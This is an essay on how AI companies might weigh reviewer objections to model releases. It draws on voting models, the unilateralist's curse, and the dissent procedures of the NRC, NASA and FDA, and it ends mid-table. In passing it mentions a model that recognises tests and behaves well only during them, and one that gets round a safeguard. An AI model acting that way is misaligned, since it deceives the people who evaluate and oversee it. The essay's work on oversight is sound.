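Real reviewers don't err independently. They often have similar training, rely on the same test data and work for the same employer. A flawed test can alarm several of them at once, and all of them may miss a danger that nobody taught them to look for.

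Suppose that one safe model in ten produces a misleading test result, which gives each reviewer a 50% chance of objecting, and that nobody objects to the other nine. Suppose also that none of the ten reviewers knows how to detect the danger in half of the dangerous models, and that each has a 40% chance of noticing it in the other half. On average, each reviewer still objects to 5% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, as before, but the panel's results are very different.

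| Objections needed | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 48% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 42% |

The number of objections now hardly matters. Adding reviewers with the same background wouldn't help, because they would miss the same half of the dangerous models. Adding one reviewer with different training could help more than adding ten with the same background.

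Most panels probably fall between these two extremes. A company can get some idea of where its own panel falls from past reviews. If objections usually come one at a time, the reviewers are judging fairly independently. If objections come in groups, the reviewers may share a source of information, or some of the models may have been obviously worse than others.

A shared mistake can also change how reviewers vote. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) models a committee that approves or rejects an innovation such as a new drug. Each member's opinion imperfectly reflects the view of the field, which may itself be wrong. If the committee approves something harmful, the members who voted for it take some personal blame. This happened with Posicor, a blood-pressure drug that killed more than 140 people, when newspapers singled out individual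 members of the advisory committee according to how they had voted.

In a large committee, one vote almost never decides the outcome, so a member who votes no gives up very little, and avoids blame if the field turns out to be wrong. Midjord and colleagues prove that however small the blame, a large enough committee will almost always reject the innovation, whatever its members know. This doesn't happen in their model if the field's combined knowledge is certain to be right and the blame is modest. A large committee then makes so few mistakes that its members have little blame to fear.

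They also found that on the advisory panels of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), each additional member reduced the likelihood of any member voting for approval by 1.3%. That is suggestive, but the FDA may assemble larger panels for more doubtful drugs. At an AI company, reviewers could also be blamed for objecting, since everyone knows at once who delayed a profitable release, while a reviewer who approved a dangerous model may never be found out. Reviewers in that position will keep their doubts to themselves, and the company will see fewer objections than it should.

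### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a related problem among people who can each act without the others' permission. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries can cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide it would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The decision depends entirely on the most optimistic country, the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

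In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people sees that value plus a random error. Everyone wants what is best for the group and acts if the action looks worthwhile. If F gives the probability that an error is below a certain size, the chance that at least one person takes a harmful action is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

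Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to vetoes. They call a case where any one person can block an action "formally equivalent" to the original, with the sign reversed. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The most pessimistic person then decides, so the group does too little, as happens when any one of ten reviewers can stop a release.

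But "The Unilateralist's Curse" discusses vetoes in only a few paragraphs, and the equivalence it draws between vetoing and acting alone concerns how often the group gets it wrong, not how much harm that does. According to the paper, the curse is milder when people can undo the action. Since a pause is easier to undo than a release, a given number of unnecessary pauses will usually do less damage than the same number of reckless releases.

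"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that people should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group is no longer biased toward either. It offers several ways to do this. The simplest is to share information and reasoning, but the ten reviewers have already done so and still disagree.

Each person can also consider what it would mean if their own judgement turned out to be decisive. A reviewer with a veto should suppose that she is the most pessimistic of the ten and that everyone else wants to proceed, then ask whether she would still object. In one version of the mathematical model, where an action is as likely to be good as bad, two people who can each act alone should go ahead only if its value seems to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. By the same reasoning,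 a reviewer should use her veto only when the AI model looks clearly bad.

This is good advice when one objection is enough to stop work, but a company should be careful about combining it with a higher threshold. If a reviewer holds back because she may be the only objector, and the company also requires a second objection, both are correcting for the same problem. Two reviewers with serious doubts might stay silent because each assumed she was alone.

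The last remedy is to let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". People keep their own opinions but follow a law, a custom or a majority vote. In their calculations for five people, majority voting does almost as well as knowing the true value. But those calculations treat overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. If each member of a ten-person panel noticed a real danger only 20% of the time, the six objections needed for a majority would occur with less than 1% of dangerous models.

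It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. They don't settle whether those millions should have a vote, but the example suggests that a company polling only its own staff could approve work that most of the people affected oppose.

### One approval or every approval

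The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many approvals an organisation should require when its members make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes from one level to the next and needs approval from all of them. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is:

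Hierarchy: p^n

Polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)^n

A panel in which anyone can veto makes the same decisions as a hierarchy. With the ten reviewers, it approves 60% of safe models and 11% of dangerous ones. If the company needed approval from only one reviewer, it would release almost every model, safe or dangerous.

A hierarchy takes less reviewing than a committee because it can stop at the first rejection. But a company that stops there doesn't find out whether other reviewers would have objected independently, which would help it decide how seriously to take the objection.

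Sah and Stiglitz prove that larger committees should require more approvals, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. So the number of objections needed to stop a project should also rise, but by less than the number of members added. Suppose the company doubles its panel to twenty. If it still requires two objections, it will stop 26% of safe models. If it requires three, it will stop 7.5% of safe models and 79% of dangerous ones, and both rates are better than with two objections out of ten. A rule that sets a fixed number of dissenters therefore needs to change whenever the size of the panel does.

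A simple majority is the best rule only in special cases. One is when members are equally likely to reject a good project and approve a bad one, and a project picked at random would on average neither gain nor lose money. Reviewers who wrongly object to 5% of safe models but miss 80% of dangerous ones are far from meeting the first condition. Because they miss so many dangerous models, the company should take notice when even a few of them object.

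Sah and Stiglitz assume that members pass on only a yes or a no. That suits a veto rule but discards information. If the limit were 1%, a reviewer who put the risk at 10% and one who put it at 1.1% would each count as one objection.

They also remark that an economy of many firms is, very roughly, a polyarchy of hierarchies. The AI industry fits this description well. A company may need every reviewer's approval, but a type of model reaches the public as soon as one company releases it. Suppose five companies have each built an equally dangerous model, and each has ten reviewers who judge independently and can all veto. The chance that at least one company releases its model is:

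1 − (1 − 0.107)^5 ≈ 43%

If every company required two objections, the chance would be about 90%. Even a very strict veto inside each company gives the public limited protection when several companies can build the same thing. Companies therefore have a reason to share the grounds for their objections with one another, and a company considering a looser rule shouldn't assume that its rivals will catch what it misses.

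### Vetoes that never end

Stopping 40% of safe models is less alarming if the company can send a stopped model back for review. If the reviewers' errors are independent each time, a safe model has a 40% chance of being stopped once but only a 6.5% chance of being stopped three times in a row, so most safe models would soon get through.

Repeating a review until nobody objects would also let some dangerous models pass. A dangerous model has an 11% chance of passing one review, but a 29% chance of passing at least one of three. A company that repeats reviews should therefore consider what the earlier ones found as well as the latest.

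Reviewers usually repeat their errors, though. If the same person objects each time on the same grounds, repeating the review won't change the result. Under a one-objection rule, a reviewer who thinks every advanced model is too dangerous effectively imposes a permanent ban on advanced models. Requiring a second objection doesn't completely solve this. If one member of a ten-person panel always objects and each of the other nine wrongly objects 5% of the time, the panel will stop 37% of safe models. That is almost as many as a one-objection rule would stop if all ten members had the 5% error rate.

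A pause can last indefinitely even if the dissenter is open to persuasion. If she objects that a model can recognise tests and behave well during them, another good result on the same tests gives her no reason to change her mind. She would need a different kind of evidence, and the company may not know how to produce it. An open-ended veto is dangerous because it doesn't distinguish between her and a colleague whom no evidence would persuade.

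### Thalidomide

The best-known case of one reviewer holding out began in September 1960, when the American drug company William S. Merrell applied to sell the sleeping pill thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined about a month earlier. She later guessed that her colleagues had chosen a newcomer because they didn't expect trouble from a pill that had been sold in Europe since 1957, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch*.

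Kelsey was one of three people assessing the drug's safety, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A chemist examined what it was made of and how consistently the company could make it, a pharmacologist examined the animal trials, and Kelsey handled the medical side. The FDA had 60 days to decide. In UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey recalls finding the claims for the drug "just too positive". She asked for better evidence.

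Frances Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide for only 60 days at a time, so she kept asking for more information for over a year. The company kept sending what it considered proof of safety and constantly pressed her to approve the drug. About a year into the dispute, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects that had affected thousands of babies. The drug had not gone on sale in the United States, and the near miss helped Congress pass a stricter drug law in 1962 (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*).

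Kelsey was right, but she hadn't predicted the birth defects when she first objected. She objected because the company had not shown the drug to be safe. The law required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety, so she didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous. A good dissenter may therefore be right that the evidence is inadequate without knowing what will go wrong.

Three features of the case made her veto work unusually well. She asked for proper clinical evidence, which the company could in principle provide. Waiting did little harm, since Americans could use other sleeping pills. And new evidence kept arriving because the drug was already on sale in Europe and elsewhere, where the harm it did to families settled the argument.

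An AI company can copy the first of these by asking dissenters what evidence they want. It can't count on the others. The delay might deprive people of something valuable, and if nobody else has released a similar model, the company may learn little just by waiting. It would have to run its own tests during the pause.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider also wanted it stopped until somebody proved it safe. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a court in Hawaii to halt the accelerator, which the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other reactions that could destroy the planet. Wagner had brought a similar case over an American collider in 1999.

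CERN's safety assessment group found no basis for concern, and its reasons did not all depend on one theory. Physicists expected any tiny black holes the collider made to evaporate at once. Two other reasons held even if that was wrong. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history without harm, and some very dense stars could not exist if such black holes could destroy them.

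The American courts rejected the lawsuit without ruling on the physics. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the District Court for Hawaii held that it had no jurisdiction. The United States had paid less than 10% of the construction costs and had no vote at CERN, so the project was not a major federal action that required an environmental review. The judge accepted that the case reflected "disagreement among scientists", but thought a federal court was the wrong place to settle it. The appeals court upheld the result in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue, and that the US government did not control the collider.

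*Can NEPA Save the World* (2009), on the legal blog Legal Planet, said the plaintiffs really wanted to stop the project until someone proved to their own satisfaction that it could not destroy the Earth. Such a veto can last forever, because the objectors decide when the proof is good enough.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), looked more closely at how good a warning has to be. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to limit the collider to energies already used in older machines, at least until experiments had disproved her fears. The court refused to hear her complaint and, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

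The court held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that science must be able to rule out an apocalyptic accident for all practical purposes. But an isolated warning was not enough. Neither was a theory that nobody had disproved, because physicists disagree about so much that this standard would make experiments impossible. Critics had to engage with the evidence against them and, however large the disaster they feared, describe a chain of events leading to it that others could check independently. Otherwise, the judges feared, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it.

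These are sensible demands to make of a reviewer with a veto, but the majority's assurances about a new kind of AI model deserve less deference than the physicists' did. CERN's scientists could point to natural collisions that had been going on for billions of years, while AI companies have no comparable record for such a model. The court also left the scientific judgement to the German government, which had no commercial product waiting for approval.

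The critics' case was already weak in 2008, because they had no good answer to the evidence from cosmic rays and stars. The collider has since run for years without destroying anything, which also counts against the more extreme predictions.

### Famous dissenters

People usually can't tell until afterwards whether a particular dissenter is more like Kelsey or more like Wagner. Choosing a rule by counting famous cases would be a mistake, because people remember the warnings that came true, as with Challenger, and seldom hear about the others.

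Kelsey's fame was partly deliberate. *Thalidomide*, an account of the affair, describes the decision to highlight her role as a key to winning reform. She deserved the credit, but the publicity makes a lone veto look more reliable than it is. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law her case helped to pass had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done more harm than good. Other economists have disputed how much of the decline the law caused, and nobody can identify the people a missing drug would have saved.

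The same problem affects the debate over the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since much progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, relies heavily on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse could have done some good by counteracting that deference.

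If reviewers at an AI company are afraid to object, a rule that looks too generous to dissenters may work about right in practice. The company can only find out by comparing all the objections they raised, including those that led to no action, with what it later learned about the models.

### Limiting the veto

Requiring a second objector is the simplest remedy, and it works best when reviewers judge independently. Its main drawback is that a lone reviewer who has found a real danger can't stop work. The company can reduce this problem by giving her time to show colleagues her evidence before it counts objections. But if she persuades one of them, the second objection isn't independent of the first.

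Another option is to let one person stop the work but have the veto lapse after, say, 30 days. If the panel stops 40% of safe models for 30 days each, the average delay per safe model is 12 days. That is much less harmful than losing 40% of them for good. The objector should be able to renew the veto if she has new evidence or the company hasn't answered her objection, as Kelsey did every 60 days. Otherwise, a company could just wait for the veto to lapse.

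A weaker version lets the dissenter force a review but not stop the work. This suits work that is easy to reverse, such as a small test inside the company, but is much less suitable for a public release, because the harm may happen before the review ends. How well either version works depends on what the investigation finds. If it finds half of the real dangers that reviewers point to, a one-objection rule whose vetoes always lapse will eventually stop about 45% of dangerous models, compared with 62% under a permanent two-objection rule.

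A company can combine the two. One objection would pause a release for 30 days, and a second would extend the pause until the company had dealt with both objections. Assuming the same figures and independent reviewers, this would stop 76% of dangerous models. About 9% of safe models would face a long pause and another 32% a 30-day delay. For most companies that seems better than any fixed number of permanent vetoes, though it depends on the quality of the investigation.

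The number of objections needed to stop work should also depend on the danger. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation should demand more approvals when bad projects are more common or cause larger losses, so fewer objections should be enough to stop the work. The table applies this to the ten independent reviewers, assuming that one model in a hundred is too dangerous. It compares the net benefit of stopping a dangerous model with the loss from pausing a safe one.

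| Benefit of stopping a dangerous model, relative to the cost of a false alarm | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 5 to 24 times | Three objections |
| 24 to 116 times | Two objections |
| 116 to 552 times | One objection |
| More than 552 times | Pause even if nobody objects |

In the earlier example, a pause costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing one, stopping it is worth $25 billion on average, or $24 billion after subtracting the cost of the pause. That net benefit is on the border between requiring two objections and three. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the net benefit is $249 billion, and one objection should be enough. In the last row of the table, the danger is great enough to justify a pause before anyone has reviewed the model, so disagreement doesn't matter.

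Requiring fewer dissenters for graver harms would tempt them to describe every danger as a threat to civilisation. The company should therefore decide in advance which kinds of danger need only one objection to stop work. Like the German court, it should also expect the objector to explain how the model could cause that harm.

Under the combined rule, the two dissenters among the ten reviewers could stop the release for more than 30 days if they had reached their conclusions separately. The lone dissenter in the variant of the case could stop it for 30 days. If the feared cyberattack could kill millions, it would be reasonable to let her delay the release longer, provided she kept giving the company something new to investigate.

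## Recording a dissent and overruling it

A company can ask a dissenter to write down her objection, have someone outside her chain of command examine it, and let the work continue only if a named person overrules her and gives reasons. The company must then answer her before it releases the model, but she has no veto, so she can't hold up a harmless one forever. If the model causes a disaster, there will be a record of who decided to go ahead and why.

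The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA have run procedures like this for years. Both have found it easier to write the rules than to persuade staff that using them is safe.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to concur with it. After the agency adopts a position, an employee who thinks it is wrong can file a "differing professional opinion."

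The NRC's (2023) directive on these opinions allowed almost any employee or contractor to file one, usually after trying to settle the matter with a manager. Filers had to identify the agency's position, explain what was wrong with it and describe what might happen if it didn't change. They also rated the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The programme didn't accept anonymous filings, but a manager could file on behalf of someone who wanted to stay unnamed.

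A panel, normally of three people, then examined the objection. If the filer had suggested members, the panel normally included one of them. The chair was a senior official, usually from another office, and could not be the filer's boss or her boss's boss. As far as possible, nobody who had helped form the disputed position sat on the panel. Before they began, the members agreed a written summary of the issues with the filer, which made it harder for them to answer a weaker objection than the one she had made. They also had to ignore her qualifications and motives, which was reasonable because filing an objection entitled her to an answer but didn't give her a vote.

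The panel gave advice, but the head of the office that had produced the disputed document usually made the decision and had to explain it in writing. This meant that officials were often judging their own office's work. Employees, but not contractors, could appeal within 15 business days to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. There was no further appeal.

| Step | Target, in business days |
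|---|---|
| Accept or reject the filing | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | 10 |
| Panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| Office head decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The target for an appeal was another 77 business days, so a dispute that went through appeal could last more than ten months even if everyone was on time.

Work did not automatically stop in the meantime. The NRC told officials to act on any filing that seemed to involve an immediate danger to the public, but otherwise the filer had to keep doing her assigned work even if she disagreed with it. In 2013 Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion about a newly discovered earthquake fault nearby. He wanted the plant to shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The agency rejected his opinion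 in 2014 and then his appeal, and the reactors ran throughout. No earthquake has wrecked the plant since, but large earthquakes are so rare that this is weak evidence that the agency was right.

An objection to a draft had a more immediate effect. Harrison (2018) explained in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that the official responsible for the document needed a "compelling reason" to sign it before the agency had evaluated the objection, so the official normally waited. That is close to an inquiry rule, and it suggests that an AI company should collect formal objections before it approves a release, while waiting is still the default.

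In March 2026 the agency cut its target time for handling differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each issue by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials with objections to drafts took an average of 7.5 business days. Congress had asked that delays be proportionate to each dispute's importance to safety, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had made similar recommendations after a workshop with former commissioners and staff.

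Twenty-one business days is about 29 calendar days, so an AI company could complete a review of this length within a 30-day pause. Under the old target, it might have released another model before settling the disagreement about the first. But rushing a review also has risks. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on drug approvals, describes a study in which approvals clustered just before official deadlines, and these approvals were associated with more safety problems later.

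### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. NASA had earlier lost the shuttle Challenger, also after engineers' worries failed to change a decision. The accident investigators recommended that NASA set up a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for budgets and schedules.

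NASA now has three such authorities, for engineering, safety and health. They also guide dissents through the system, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). Engineers who disagree with a project manager therefore have their own line of bosses, who don't depend on the project for promotion. If the two sides can't agree, the issue goes to the next level in both chains, as NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains, and it can go as high as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

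Any individual can dissent, but NASA discourages doing so over small things. The older *Dissenting Opinion Process* required a sound rationale, an issue important enough for higher management, and a specific request to have the dissent recorded and resolved. Someone who thought "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" didn't qualify. In 2020 NASA renamed the procedure "Formal Dissent". Its definition calls for a timely review by higher management but sets no deadline.

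Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dissenter receives the manager's decision in writing and can appeal to the next level. Under NASA's rules for space-flight projects, it is preferable to settle a dispute before acting, but a dissent doesn't stop work by itself. A project manager may go ahead at risk if the next level of both chains knows about it.

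The best-known case came in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight after the Columbia accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since a crew that found damage could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue flight arrived. He also thought that waiting would create other risks by squeezing the remaining flights into less time. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on the record but didn't appeal, because they too thought the crew could shelter in the station. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

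Griffin's decision was defensible, though one safe landing doesn't prove that he was right. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, he knew exactly what his specialists feared and could explain why he was accepting the risk.

### Fear of filing

A dissent procedure doesn't help if people are afraid to use it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a survey of NRC employees who had formally objected. Three-quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

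The survey was small because few people use the process, and an employee who has lost an argument may blame the dispute for a bad review that had another cause. NRC staff raised both points in a study of reprisals, which the agency released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). But in 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower scores in the rating period right after they objected to a draft, though he couldn't show that the objections were the reason.

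Their colleagues seem to have noticed. In a 2015 survey of the whole agency, about a third of employees thought that using the formal processes harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. About 62% were willing to use them. Of the roughly 15% who weren't, 82% feared negative consequences. Employees had these concerns even though 77% considered it safe to speak up at the agency, compared with 45% in 1998.

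Silence on that scale would weaken a review panel. In the earlier example, ten independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of noticing a subtle danger. If only 62% of those who noticed it were willing to object, each reviewer's chance of objecting would fall to 12.4%.

| Objections needed | Dangerous models stopped if everyone speaks up | If 62% speak up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 73% |
| 2 | 62% | 36% |

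Fear would therefore cost the company more under a rule that needs two objections than under one that needs a single objection.

Staff may also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two processes. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes worked, while the officials who ruled on the objections mostly complained about the time this took. Many interviewees thought the agency should keep the processes even if they never changed a decision, because staff would still have a formal way to get an answer. That may be good for morale, but a reviewer who expects a catastrophe wants an objection to be able to change the decision.

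It is hard to establish how often filings change decisions. In *Stifling Dissent*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight compared the dissent channels of several US agencies and found few public cases in which using one had led to change. Some successes may never become public, especially if a manager gives way before the formal process begins. The number of filings doesn't help much either. NRC employees use the formal processes about ten times a year or less, which could mean that they settle most disputes informally or that they are afraid to file. Harrison warned against treating a rise or fall in that number as a measure of success.

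Fear can affect the people who hear appeals too. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told lawmakers that the administration could fire him on any given day, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*. The White House had already removed his colleague Christopher Hanson. Officials who fear for their jobs will find it hard to uphold an objection to something their superiors want. NASA has had similar trouble. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees sent its interim head a formal dissent against cuts and other changes. They warned of a culture of fear that silenced staff, Flying magazine reported.

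Written objections can at least reach people whose jobs don't depend on the agency. In September 2026 two members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every formal objection to its sweeping revision of its rules, and for management's responses. They gave the agency 15 days to reply, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

### Disputed drugs

The best numbers on recorded disagreement come from the FDA, which must publish its internal reviews soon after approving a new drug. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) went through the documents for all 174 new drugs the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. They looked for cases in which reviewers or managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug, who should take it, or what conditions to attach.

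| Subject of disagreement | Drugs | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 42 | 24% |
| Whether to approve the drug | 12 | 7% |
| Which patients it was for | 10 | 6% |
| Conditions such as warnings, follow-up studies or labelling | 35 | 20% |

Some drugs appear in more than one row. Disagreement was common, but it was usually about how to approve a drug safely rather than whether to approve it.

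The researchers counted 155 instances of disagreement, of which only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. The rest involved different disciplines or the agency's leaders. This fits the earlier point that a reviewer with different training may add more to a panel than several similar ones. In disputes over approval, the people opposed were most often medical reviewers, team leaders and statisticians. Office directors took part in five of these instances and never recommended against the drug.

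The study covered only drugs that went on sale, including 12 whose approval was in dispute. For 11 of those 12, the FDA required further research after approval or a plan for managing the risks. The dissent may have led to these requirements, but the FDA imposes similar ones on many drugs whose approval nobody disputes.

MacGregor and colleagues did not test whether the disputed drugs turned out to be more dangerous, and 12 drugs would have been too few for a clear answer. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2017 that about 32% of new drugs approved in the previous decade had a significant safety problem after approval, such as a new warning. If a dispute over approval raised this figure by half, to 48%, about six of the 12 drugs would have had a problem. But even if disputed drugs were no riskier than others, there would be about a 15% chance that six or more of the 12 had one.

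The FDA also sometimes goes against its outside advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* counted 207 votes on initial approvals between 2010 and 2021 and found 25 that didn't match the outcome. Twenty of these were votes against drugs the agency approved, and five were votes for drugs it never approved. Some of the advisers who voted no had wanted to wait for the results of further trials.

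Later studies may have less evidence to examine. In 2019 the FDA began replacing each discipline's separate review with one document written by the whole team, as *Evaluating integration in collaborative cross-disciplinary FDA new drug reviews* describes. This avoids repetition, but MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the agency would still publish its disagreements. A statistician who can no longer publish her own review has to get her objection into a document she writes with the colleagues who disagree with her.

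### Eteplirsen

The FDA's most closely documented dispute of this kind came in 2016, over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease can't make enough of the protein dystrophin, and they gradually lose the ability to walk and then to breathe. The main evidence for the drug came from a trial with only 12 boys. The agency's reviewers thought this evidence was too weak, and a narrow majority of the outside advisers agreed.

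Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway. It produced a small increase in dystrophin, which she considered reasonably likely to help patients. Ellis Unger, who led the office that had reviewed the drug, appealed against his boss's decision through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes. He feared that eteplirsen was a "scientifically elegant placebo" and that approving it would give families false hope. An internal board heard the appeal, and the final decision fell to the FDA's head, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock's judgement in September. The agency approved the drug days later.

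Unger lost his appeal, but it paused the approval for about two months. The agency also published both sides' arguments, which showed that the dispute wasn't only about dystrophin. The published material included an account of Woodcock's concern that the company might run out of money for research if the FDA turned the drug down.

Later events did not settle who was right. The FDA had told the company to confirm the benefit in another trial and report by 2021, but the company missed the deadline. European regulators, looking at much the same evidence, refused to approve the drug in 2018. Califf's decision also shows the limits of an appeal, because he could have judged the evidence himself but mostly relied on the judgement of the official whose decision Unger was challenging. An AI company's board could easily defer to its chief executive in the same way.

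### The outcomes nobody sees

Even a perfect record of dissents and approvals would be a poor guide to how often dissenters are right, because it would contain no outcomes for the products that officials blocked. If reviewers disagreed about 40 drugs, half of them harmful, and officials approved 12 and blocked 28, the record would contain outcomes for only the 12.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
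|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Blocked | 18 | 10 | 28 |

The dissenters were right about half of the drugs. But only two of the 12 approved drugs caused harm, so anyone who checks only those may conclude that dissenters are wrong five times out of six. They look unreliable mainly because officials blocked the drugs they had the strongest case against. The record of approved drugs also leaves out the ten acceptable drugs that officials wrongly blocked, so it doesn't show what was lost by listening to the dissenters.

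AI companies face a worse version of this problem, because they have far fewer models to review than the FDA has drugs. The records are better for showing how a company treats dissent: how often reviewers object, whether anyone answers them before the release, what conditions result, and what happens to the objectors' careers. A company could also learn from checking whether dissenters' specific predictions came true, such as a prediction that a model would get round a particular safeguard.

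### What to write down

A dissent should be specific enough for someone else to check. For either of the two dissenters among the ten reviewers, it should contain at least:

- the decision she objects to, including the version of the model and whether the objection is to training, internal use or release;
- the harm she fears, how the model could cause it, and her credence that it will happen within a stated period;
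- the evidence, including any result she thinks her colleagues have misread and anything she wasn't allowed to see;
- what she wants the company to do, and what would change her mind.

A dissenter should be able to record her objection in a few pages and during working hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sensibly gives its employees official time to prepare their filings, because otherwise only the angriest would file.

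The person who overrules her should reply before the work goes ahead. The reply should contain:

- the name of the person taking responsibility, and the date;
- a summary of the objection that the dissenter accepts as accurate;
- an answer to each of her main reasons, and the decider's own estimate of the risk;
- whether the decider thinks she is wrong about the danger or is accepting the danger for the sake of something else, such as the model's benefits or a lead over competitors;
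- the assumptions on which the decision depends.

Telling a dissenter that most of the panel disagreed does not answer any of her reasons. The written dissent and the written reasons for overruling it should both go to the board, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully ensures at present. The dissenter should also be able to appeal to the board before the release.

The list of assumptions matters because people may later copy the decision when its reasons no longer apply. Griffin accepted the risk to Discovery partly because its crew could shelter in the space station. The crew of a 2009 shuttle flight to the Hubble telescope couldn't have reached the station, so NASA kept a second shuttle ready on another launch pad to rescue them.

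## Settling the disagreement and ending the pause

Once a dissenter has written down her objection and someone has answered it, the company knows roughly what its reviewers disagree about. A pause can help them find out who is right, but only if somebody plans how to use the time. If the ten reviewers stopped work for a month and then repeated their old arguments, eight would probably still say 0.1% and two 10%.

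### Choosing a test

The dissenters' written objections should already state what would change their minds. Before anyone runs a test, the majority should do the same, and everyone should say how far each possible result would move their estimate. Otherwise people can explain away almost any result.

The most useful test is one on which the two sides make very different predictions and whose result would change their estimates of the catastrophe. Suppose the company offers to hire outside security experts to spend two weeks trying to make the model break into a replica of a hospital's network. The dissenters give the experts a 60% chance of success, and the other eight reviewers give them 5%. Repeating the company's standard tests would be cheaper, but everyone expects the model to pass those, so a pass would persuade nobody.

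Writing down the revised estimates in advance also lets the company check them for consistency. What a reviewer believes now should equal the average of what she expects to believe after the test:

estimate now = P(success) × estimate after a success + P(failure) × estimate after a failure

A dissenter who puts the risk at 10% might say that a successful attack would raise her estimate to 15%. If she gives the attack a 60% chance of success, she has to accept that a failed attack would lower her estimate to 2.5%, because 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 10%. If she says that no result could lower her estimate, she can't consistently say that any result would raise it. She may still be right about the danger, but the company will know that this test can't settle her objection. If she objects to every advanced model, probably no test of this particular model can settle it.

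| | Now | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
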